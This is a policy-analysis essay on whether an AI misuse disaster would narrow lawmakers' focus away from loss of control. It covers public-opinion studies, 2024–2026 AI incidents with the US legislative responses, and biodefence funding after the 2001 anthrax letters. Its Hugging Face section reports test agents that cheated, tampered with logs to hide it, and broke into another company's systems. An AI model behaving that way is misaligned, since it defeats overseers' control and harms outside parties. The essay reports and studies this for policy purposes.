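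By contrast, *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* links higher numbers of COVID-19 cases and deaths to fewer tweets about climate change, and takes this as support for the original hypothesis that worry is finite. But people can worry about climate change without tweeting about it, so finite attention would explain the finding just as well. Stronger evidence for finite worry comes from before the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues cite studies in which concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review that calls the evidence mixed, notes that this concern also falls during armed conflicts. An attack on the grid might feel more like a war than a pandemic, particularly if a foreign state was responsible.

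Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 climate change had become a permanent worry for many British people, which would explain why the pandemic didn't displace it. Misalignment may not yet be a worry of that kind. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, in June 2024, thought existential risks from AI were much less likely than immediate harms. A less familiar worry could be easier to displace, although the public heard far more about AI over the next two years.

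On the other hand, misuse and misalignment have more in common than a virus and climate change do. In the study by Sisco and colleagues, worry about COVID-19 tended to rise with worry about climate change, only partly because people saw them as related. Fear of AI attackers might spread to misaligned AI at least as easily.

Funding could depend more on worry than on attention. According to *Credible Threat*, people who saw a greater threat from coronavirus or climate change were more likely to support government spending on research to reduce that risk, whatever their politics. If the same is true of AI, voters who remained worried about loss of control after the grid attack would probably still support alignment research. But the finding is a correlation across individuals, and voters rarely decide research budgets.

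### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the cause of an AI disaster and then measured support for different policies, though several studies come close. The experiments on human attribution of causality compare misuse with misalignment, but they measure judgments about causes rather than support for laws. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people to choose between regulatory proposals that differ in purpose, in whether governments or companies are in charge, and in whether the rules are national or international, but it doesn't tell them about a disaster. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a survey of 1,099 Americans to examine how trust and perceived risk relate to support for slowing AI development or banning some kinds of it, also without varying a cause.

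The experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Everyone except a control group would read about the same blackout, which killed 4,000 people, and only the stated cause would vary.

| Version | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Control | No story |
| Ordinary hackers | Extremists cause the blackout without using AI |
| Obedient agent | Extremists use an AI agent that does exactly what they ask |
| Disobedient agent | Extremists ask for a blackout in one city, and the agent spreads it across the region |
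| No attacker | The utility's own agent causes the blackout |

Participants would then rate their support for specific measures, including longer sentences for hackers, customer checks, tests for loss of control, and alignment research. They would also divide a fixed budget among these measures. The ratings would show absolute narrowing, and the budget would show relative narrowing, which ratings can miss because people can support every measure.

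Suppose the control group rates alignment research at 5.0 out of 10. If the obedient-agent group rates it at 5.6 and the ordinary-hackers group stays at 5.0, the AI's part in the attack has broadened concern. If the obedient-agent group rates it at 4.4, that would be evidence of narrowing, unless the ordinary-hackers group's rating fell just as much. If the rating rose only in the versions with a disobedient agent or no attacker, people would be responding to misalignment, and a pure misuse disaster would do little to raise support for alignment research.

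Researchers would need about 400 people per version, or 2,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 (Cohen's d) between any two versions. That is a fifth as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The researchers should also question the same people again a few months later, because lawmaking is slow. Polls taken after the real AI incidents of 2026 can't replace this experiment, because those incidents differed in many ways besides their cause.

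### Voters and the people who write policy

Even a perfect survey experiment on the public would be of limited use for predicting a law's details, because a handful of committee members, agency officials and advisers write most of them, and they don't necessarily see AI as the public does. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison of American voters with AI experts, in which both groups favoured regulation but voters thought large-scale risks to society were more likely and more serious.

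Officials also work under limits that survey participants don't have. A voter can worry about both hackers and misaligned AI, but a committee with one free hearing date has to choose between them. The legislature's focus could therefore narrow even if public concern about loss of control didn't change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

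Public worry might not correct a narrow policy framing, since Congress didn't follow the public's lead on ethics in Schiff's Twitter study. Voters who wanted action on every kind of AI risk could also be fairly satisfied with a law on hackers.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on officials, but would struggle to recruit enough of them. Detecting an effect as large as the one in the Arkansas study would take about 120 participants for each version of the story, and no congressional committee has that many members. Busy officials might also hand the survey to an assistant, or give the answer they would give a journalist. How officials acted after real AI incidents is probably better evidence.

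## How governments responded to AI incidents from 2024 to 2026

From 2024 to 2026, officials had to deal with faked voices and images, hackers who used AI agents, and a break-in by AI agents that nobody had told to attack. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but each gives some evidence of whether officials address only the danger an incident exposes or also consider AI's other risks. Most of the responses came from the United States, where most of the companies involved are based.

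| Event | Who or what caused it | Officials' term | Main responses | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden calls, January 2024 | A political consultant | "Artificial" voice | Federal ruling on robocalls | Misuse |
| Sexual deepfakes, from 2023 | People who made and shared them | "Digital forgery" | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Misuse |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | A developer announced a model that was very good at hacking | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | Executive order and a draft bill | Misuse in the order, both in the bill |
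| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents, during a test | "Rogue AI" | Bills, a Senate inquiry and a voluntary accord | Both |
| Wave of cyberattacks, autumn 2026 | People using AI tools | AI-enabled attacks | Warnings and security advice | Misuse |

### Cloned voices and sexual deepfakes

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call that used an AI-generated copy of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million for disguising where the calls came from. New Hampshire also prosecuted him, but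 a jury acquitted him in 2025.

The FCC was able to rule in only 18 days because it was interpreting an existing law and had already asked for comments on AI and robocalls the previous November. The ruling covered scam and sales calls as well as election calls. It imposed no duties on companies that make voice-cloning software.

Governments took longer to respond to sexual deepfakes. In October 2023 a student in Texas turned ordinary photographs of Elliston Berry, who was 14, and other girls into fake nudes and shared them. Three months later, fakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, and President Donald Trump signed it in May 2025. The law makes publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime, with up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Platforms must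 remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

This law goes beyond the problem that prompted it by covering real photographs as well as fakes. But it places duties on people who publish images and platforms that host them, and does not address what AI systems do by themselves. Both cases are weak tests of whether misuse narrows the policy framing of AI risk, because a fake phone call gives people little reason to raise alignment.

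The hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was a better test. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. The House Homeland Security Committee called Anthropic to testify at a hearing on AI, quantum computing and cloud security. A security committee thus took up the campaign and treated it as a security problem, much as agenda-setting theory would predict.

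### Claude Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model far better at hacking than earlier ones. No one had used it in an attack, but the announcement changed the debate in Washington. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the administration, after dismissing national security risks from AI for months, began to consider licensing models before release, as the FDA does with drugs.

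The result was more modest. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does four main things:

- Federal agencies must strengthen their computer defences and set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software flaws.
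- The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
- Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners. This is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence requirement.
- The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to hack.

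The order does not address models that evade their developers or pursue the wrong goals. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) came close to the subject by describing models that can carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure.

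On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. This measure was much tougher than the order, but it was also about who could use the model.

### A broader bill with the same trigger

Two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking ability had moved her to support the draft. So the draft and the order had partly the same cause, but the draft covered a wider range of dangers.

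The draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely follows those in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows. SB 53's definition covers loss of control as well as misuse. The three texts differ more on which incidents a company must report.

| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Great American AI Act draft | June executive order |
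|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for coverage | Catastrophic risk, including loss of control | Much the same, but harm need not come from a single incident | Hacking ability |
| Must an incident cause harm before a company has to report it? | Usually | No | No reporting duty |
| Does a model that deceives its developer to evade controls count? | Yes | Not listed | No reporting duty |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |

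The draft thus covers more incidents that hurt nobody than the state laws do, but it covers less deception by models. This gap matters because deception may be the only sign of misalignment before a model does anything else wrong.

Kingdon's theory explains the breadth of the draft fairly well. Bullock notes that some of the draft's transparency provisions copy SB 53 almost word for word. California passed that law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, so a tested definition that included loss of control was available when Mythos made Congress want to act. The White House, by contrast, gave the work to agencies that deal with hackers, and those agencies had no comparable text to start from.

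This is some of the best evidence that worry about misuse can lead to broader policy. But the draft was not a response to an attack, so its sponsors faced no grieving families or known culprits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which would probably have suspended the laws it copied.

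### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later described the incident to senators. OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents to measure their hacking ability. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

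The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in an offshoot of that larger effort. OpenAI's staff had asked for hacking inside a test, but not for an attack on another company or a cover-up, so the incident is a case of misalignment as well as a temporary loss of control.

The June executive order was badly suited to the Hugging Face incident. Its section on crime concerns people who use AI to hack, but no person had decided to hack Hugging Face. Its voluntary checks would take place shortly before a company shared a model with partners, but these agents caused the damage during testing.

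State law covers the incident better, but it has gaps. Nobody died or was injured, so the break-in would not count as a reportable loss of control under SB 53. The cover-up might count, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer. It exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the break-in could count without any injury, but the deception would not count by itself.

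Within days, on 23 July, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill directly to the incident. This power would be useful against both an agent used by an attacker and one that disobeys instructions.

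On the same day, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, developed from the June draft. It would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits of how they manage catastrophic risk. They must have written most of it before the break-in, but a co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, presented the news as an argument for the bill, calling a system's escape from its testing environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

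*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, asked for added language on containing AI systems because of the Hugging Face incident. His request suggests that the bill probably covered loss of control only thinly. A misalignment incident had therefore prompted a request for a specific rule on misalignment, just as the deepfakes had prompted one on deepfakes.

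### The Senate inquiry and the "Rogue AI" hearing

The Senate's main inquiry began in September, about seven weeks after the first bills. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand internal messages and technical records about the break-in. By then OpenAI and outside investigators had each published a technical report. Hawley thought the company had given those investigators too little access.

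Hawley's letter went well beyond the break-in. He promised to examine "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*) and cited warnings from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

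Politicians used the same incident to support both a request for information and one of the most far-reaching proposals in AI policy. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a regulator had written safety rules.

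On 30 September Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The title combines the idea of machines outside human control with the language of counterterrorism. Hawley said Altman had declined to appear.

The witnesses were unusual for a homeland security committee. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes five of them, three of whom work on the risks of AI acting by itself: Painter; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now makes AI forecasts; and Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation, Apollo Research, tests models for deception. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and recommended independent tests throughout a model's development. So a security committee did invite alignment researchers when they had the most direct expertise on the event, as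 Birkland's work on seismologists would suggest.

A fourth witness, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm, asked senators to consider strict liability when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for certain harms even if it was not careless. Criminal law usually depends on what a person intended, so it is hard to use when an AI agent acts alone. Hawley liked the idea of making companies pay for what their systems break. The rule would apply to more than misalignment, since after the grid attack it could apply whether or not the agent had obeyed the extremists.

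The day before the hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sought a similar result with existing law. It sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking a court to bar OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless. Like Delta's computer-trespass claim against CrowdStrike, the suit applies a law aimed at hackers to a technology company.

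The testimony of the fifth witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos, shows how easily one hearing can cover both dangers. He described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system helped a human attacker by directing them towards the utility's control network and quickly trying thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Gaudette asked for better sharing of threat information and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack.

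If an attack like that succeeded, Gaudette would probably speak first and longest. We can't tell from the hearing whether Painter and Hobbhahn would be invited.

### The White House adds alignment

On 29 September, the day before the hearing, Trump announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the results. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls are supposed to monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" and prevent models from hacking.

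The same administration produced both the June order and the accord. After Mythos raised the fear that people would use AI to hack, the White House wrote an order about hacking ability and criminals. It agreed to the accord's text about alignment after Hugging Face, where the agents had acted by themselves. This suggests that the type of event influences the frame, and that a pure misuse disaster may not draw officials' attention to misalignment.

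But other things had changed between June and September. The insiders' warnings had received wide coverage, and OpenAI had more incidents to explain. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The administration issued the order alone, but the companies signed the accord, and they may have preferred a general promise about alignment to a precise rule.

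The accord has no enforcement mechanism, but Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line saying that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law "over time". When reporters asked about people using models for harm, Trump returned to the older frame and promised that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch those responsible. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

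Trump then gave the job to security officials, announcing a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early December the force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year. After an attack by a hostile state, an intelligence chief would have more urgent work than dealing with deceptive models.

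### Attacks by people in the autumn

While Congress was discussing rogue agents, ordinary hackers were using AI more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to stronger ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches probably involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world.

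Most of the official responses were warnings and conventional advice. The British centre thought that the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not a new type, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the ones it had seen. Gaudette had told the Senate much the same about industrial systems.

This wave of attacks is the closest thing to a real test of whether misuse pushes loss of control off the agenda, and in its first three months it didn't. Some of the most ambitious proposals on loss of control appeared in November and early December, when the attacks were well under way. But it was a weak test, because the attacks were spread over many victims and countries and never gave the public a shared moment of alarm. Cybersecurity agencies could also handle them under existing powers, and legislators didn't have to choose between the two subjects.

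### The bills before Congress in December

By mid-September, advocacy groups and senators from both parties were pushing for a federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate asking for binding safety standards, citing the summer's incidents, loss of control and whistleblowers. The signatories included AI safety organisations, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, which do not focus on AI. A bipartisan Senate bill seemed close, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models.

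Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft from this leading company thus includes loss of control, whereas the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expects AI companies to blame disasters on the wrong people using AI. However, the Hugging Face break-in would have fallen far below the draft's threshold.

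National security specialists were grouping the same dangers together. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposed in November, would sort AI models into hazard levels, as the government already does with nuclear facilities and germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would test the levels against real incidents. Adding loss of control to a security framework resembles what Schiff found with ethics, which was added to the existing aims of American AI strategy.

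By 4 December, three main bills were under discussion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
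| Condition for release | Meeting the government's safety standards | Government approval | No binding federal standards |
| Republican support | One sponsor | None | None confirmed |

The SAFE AI Act does the most to address loss of control. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, a description that closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. The regulator could also require companies to maintain a set level of human oversight and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. These powers would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law.

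Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, justified it by pointing to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She also mentioned threats to critical infrastructure and national security. The bill was still a discussion draft in December, and none of the three was close to becoming law. Trump opposed federal legislation on AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called a consensus elusive. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

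In June the leading draft would have suspended state laws in return for audits and reports. In December all three bills left stronger state laws in place and would let the government stop a model. The Hugging Face incident is the most obvious reason for the change, and sponsors cited it repeatedly.

### Public opinion before and after

Americans were worried about AI well before any of these incidents. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. The biggest increase came after the release of ChatGPT rather than after an attack. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

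After the incidents of 2026, a poll for the newsletter Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. This probably doesn't show that voters changed their minds, since most already wanted one three years earlier. Measuring a change would require asking similar people the same question before April and after July 2026.

These polls are also about AI in general. A voter who fears hackers and one who fears AI that disobeys people can both want a slowdown, so the polls don't show whether the Hugging Face break-in made people more worried about loss of control in particular, or whether the autumn attacks shifted their worry back to misuse.

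If the public had already wanted slower AI development since 2023, public opinion doesn't explain well why Congress produced its strongest bills in late 2026. The incidents gave legislators specific stories to tell, and the insiders made those stories credible. Schiff's Twitter study is consistent with this explanation.

### Events that came too close together

The effect of any single incident in 2026 is hard to measure because so many events happened close together. Mythos raised fears of misuse in April, and within four months OpenAI's agents had caused a different kind of alarm. Coxon's resignation and Hawley's letter came in the same week. The autumn attacks overlapped with the Senate hearing, the accord and the midterm elections. The laws proposed in December differed greatly from those proposed in March, and there are at least five possible explanations for the change.

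The Hugging Face incident also raised concerns about both misuse and loss of control. A company had deliberately built agents that could hack, and the agents then did so. Legislators may have supported the same bill on shutdown powers for different reasons, some because the agents disobeyed and others because they saw what such agents could do for a criminal.

California had put evading control into law ten months before the break-in, and the June draft already had similar language. Loss of control was therefore part of American policy before the incidents of 2026, which led to more sponsors, stronger remedies and a Senate hearing with "loss of control" in its title.

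These incidents also provide little evidence of how governments would respond to a much larger one. Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, and officials had months to hear from several kinds of expert, whereas they might have only days after a catastrophe that killed 4,000 people. In 2026 the executive branch was usually the fastest to adopt new measures. Trump signed the narrower June order about two months after the Mythos announcement, while the broader bill prompted by the same announcement had still not passed six months later.

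### Loss of control after a large misuse disaster

If the grid attack happened in February 2027 and the agent did exactly what the extremists asked, loss of control would already be a much more established policy concern than it was in 2023. State laws and bills before Congress would already mention it, and senators would know researchers who could testify about it. The groups that signed the September letter would still want binding standards. Sponsors could cite the blackout as a reason to pass one of the existing bills, all of which would let the government block a model that could attack a power grid.

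New incidents would probably also keep attention on whether companies can control their AI agents. Hurricanes rarely strike a given city, but companies run AI agents every day, and OpenAI alone disclosed several embarrassing cases in 2026. If agents kept breaking into other people's systems, reporters and senators would have new reasons to ask about control, even during a campaign against hackers. This depends on companies reporting what their agents do, which is why the duties to report deception and harmless incidents matter.

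Pressure to narrow the framing would come first from the White House. It has an executive order on AI-assisted hacking that it could strengthen within days, and an intelligence chief already in charge of AI. Its accord on alignment is voluntary, so companies could neglect it without breaking any law. In Congress, the SAFE AI Act's liability rule for unintended actions would seem irrelevant to an attack in which the AI agent followed its instructions. The Act's limits on capability growth would be even harder to justify if officials wanted stronger models for defence.

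Loss of control would therefore probably remain a named risk but lose urgency and some of its binding rules, at least in the first few months. This would be relative narrowing. The outlook for loss-of-control policy would be much better if the agent exceeded its orders, because legislators have already seen from the Hugging Face incident that agents can do this, and Congress has a liability rule written for it.

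Absolute narrowing would most likely come from a federal law that overrode state laws. California and New York already require developers to report some loss-of-control incidents. A federal law against AI-assisted attacks, rushed through after a disaster, could suspend those requirements without replacing them, especially if companies asked for a single national standard in return for their support. The law's clause on state powers could then matter more to alignment than anything its sponsors said about rogue AI. Several of the 2026 proposals would have overridden at least some state laws, although the three main December bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

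## Where research money went after shocks

A law that names loss of control doesn't fund research on it. Some advocates hope that any major AI incident would frighten governments and donors into funding research on AI risk in general. American biodefence is the best-documented precedent. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government spent billions of dollars preparing for germs that terrorists might use, and microbiologists who studied other germs soon complained that their field was shrinking.

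### The biodefence budget

Fiscal year 2001 is a good baseline because it ended on 30 September 2001, days before the first anthrax death. The table gives US spending in millions of dollars. The civilian totals come from a department-by-department count in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*. They exclude the Defense Department, emergency payments to the Postal Service, and Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs that received its money in a few very large instalments. The last two columns show the budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that received most of the new research money. These figures come from NIAID's reply to the critics, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005).

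| Fiscal year | Civilian biodefence | NIAID biodefence research | Other NIAID research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 418 | 42 | 1,999 |
| 2002 | 3,337 | 187 | 2,153 |
| 2003 | 4,551 | 1,162 | 2,445 |
| 2004 | 5,075 | 1,600 | 2,542 |
| 2005 | 5,202 | 1,658 | 2,646 |
| 2006 | 5,043 | 1,664 (estimate) | 2,695 (estimate) |

Civilian biodefense spending rose eightfold in a year and about twelvefold by 2005, and it stayed high. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, use a somewhat wider definition and find that the government spent between $5.5 billion and $6 billion every year from 2006 to 2013, excluding BioShield. So a shock can keep a research field well funded for more than a decade, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes an AI disaster would do the same for alignment research.

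But the money was unevenly distributed even within biodefence. Programmes to stop states and terrorists from acquiring biological weapons, which include the select agent rules, received $40 million in 2001 and about $122 million in 2007. Their share of all federal biodefence spending, including the Defense Department's, fell from 3% to 2%, while most of the money went to detecting and surviving an attack. The focus therefore narrowed in relative terms, even though these programmes were aimed at the same attackers as the rest of the spending. After the grid attack, a government could similarly spend heavily on intrusion detection and emergency generators, and very little on overseeing what AI developers release.

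### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005 the journal Science published an open letter to NIH director Elias Zerhouni. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University helped organise it, and 758 microbiologists signed it, according to Miller in *Scientists*. They argued that biodefence was drawing money, institutions and people away from the rest of microbiology, and supported this with counts of NIAID grants.

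| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed bioweapon agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many |
| Other microbes that cause disease | 627 | 457 | 27% fewer |
| Model microbes used in basic research | 490 | 289 | 41% fewer |

Another 77 scientists who worked at NIH itself then joined the criticism, and Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers (Miller, *NIH scientists criticize agency*).

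NIAID replied that the biodefence money was new. The Bush administration had already decided to give about $1.5 billion to some agency, and if NIH hadn't received it in 2003, the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security would have. NIAID also disputed the grant counts. The letter's organisers had looked at grants from four review panels, but NIAID's grants in bacterial physiology came through 21 panels in 2000 and 30 in 2004. They had searched a database for the names of diseases, which also picks up grants that mention plague in their summaries but don't fund research on it. Their second period was eight months shorter than the first.

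The shorter period explains only part of the decline. Scaling the later counts up to a full five years still leaves 16% fewer grants for other disease-causing microbes and 32% fewer for model microbes. The objection about panels is more serious, because scientists may have sent their applications elsewhere. According to NIAID's own figures, which cover all its panels, research project grants outside biodefence rose from 3,242 in 2001 to 3,478 in 2003, then fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, which NIAID blamed on inflation and a flattening budget. Spending on these grants rose every year.

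Between 2001 and 2005, NIAID's budget outside biodefence grew by 32%. As a rough comparison, NIH's whole budget outside biodefence grew by 31%. The anthrax letters therefore seem to have had little effect on the dollar amount spent on other infectious disease research, although that research's share of NIAID's budget fell from 98% to 61%.

Some biodefence spending came from existing research budgets rather than new money. Birmingham (2003), in *The growing pains of biodefense*, reports that the administration told NIAID to pay for an anthrax vaccine, and that Congress then withdrew the money meant for it. NIAID had to find $233 million over two years from its existing grants. Its director, Anthony Fauci, said that half of the first year's share would come from biodefence and half from AIDS and other research, and that biodefence would cover all of the second year's. To save money, NIAID cut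 five-year grants to four and a half years.

So NIAID overstated its case in 2005 when it wrote that biodefence funds "did not and will not" divert resources from other important research. The sum was small, since even the full $233 million was under 5% of NIAID's spending outside biodefence in those two years. But the episode shows how diversion can happen even while a field's total funding is growing. Officials announce an urgent task, the money for it falls through, and the agency makes up the shortfall from existing grants. If a president ordered the government's AI testing centre to check every power company's software within three months of the grid attack, the centre's work on loss of control could suffer in the same way.

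### Whether the money helped against natural disease

NIAID argued that other research had benefited from biodefence. Its funding for tuberculosis research rose by 105% between 2000 and 2004, and its funding for salmonella research rose by 270%. Both were on its list of more than 50 priority organisms, along with influenza and the SARS coronavirus, so biodefence money could pay for some of the work. The letter's list of important diseases also included both. These figures measure spending rather than patients helped. Part of the growth came from a general doubling of NIH's budget that began before the attacks.

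Ten years later, most civilian biodefence money was for programmes that, at least officially, also had other goals, such as helping hospitals cope with a sudden rush of patients. Sell and Watson put the 2014 budget at $6.69 billion and found that 88% of it was for such programmes.

A smallpox vaccine is better evidence of an actual benefit. Sell and Watson list $120 million that NIH spent on scaling up production of a vaccine made from a weakened virus called MVA, and they class the spending as serving biodefence alone. In 2022, mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread around the world without an attack, and health workers gave people an MVA vaccine to prevent it. The vaccine worked for both because the two viruses are closely related, so it would not have helped against malaria.

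Preparation for natural pandemics mostly needed a separate scare to attract funding. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts nearly $8 billion for pandemic and bird flu separately from its biodefence totals, and much of that money followed alarm about bird flu in Asia. By analogy, funding to stop AI-assisted hackers would help alignment research where the two problems share a method, but other alignment research might not be funded until there was a misalignment incident.

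### What the renamed institutes did with their money

The British and American AI safety institutes changed their names in 2025, and both governments stressed security. The British institute's budget didn't obviously shrink. Four months after the renaming, the government's June 2025 Spending Review gave the AI Security Institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reports that the wider AI settlement runs for four years from 2026–27, which would make the institute's share £60 million a year. The institute gives its funding as £66 million a year, which pays for work on criminal misuse, weapons and hacking as well as on loss of control.

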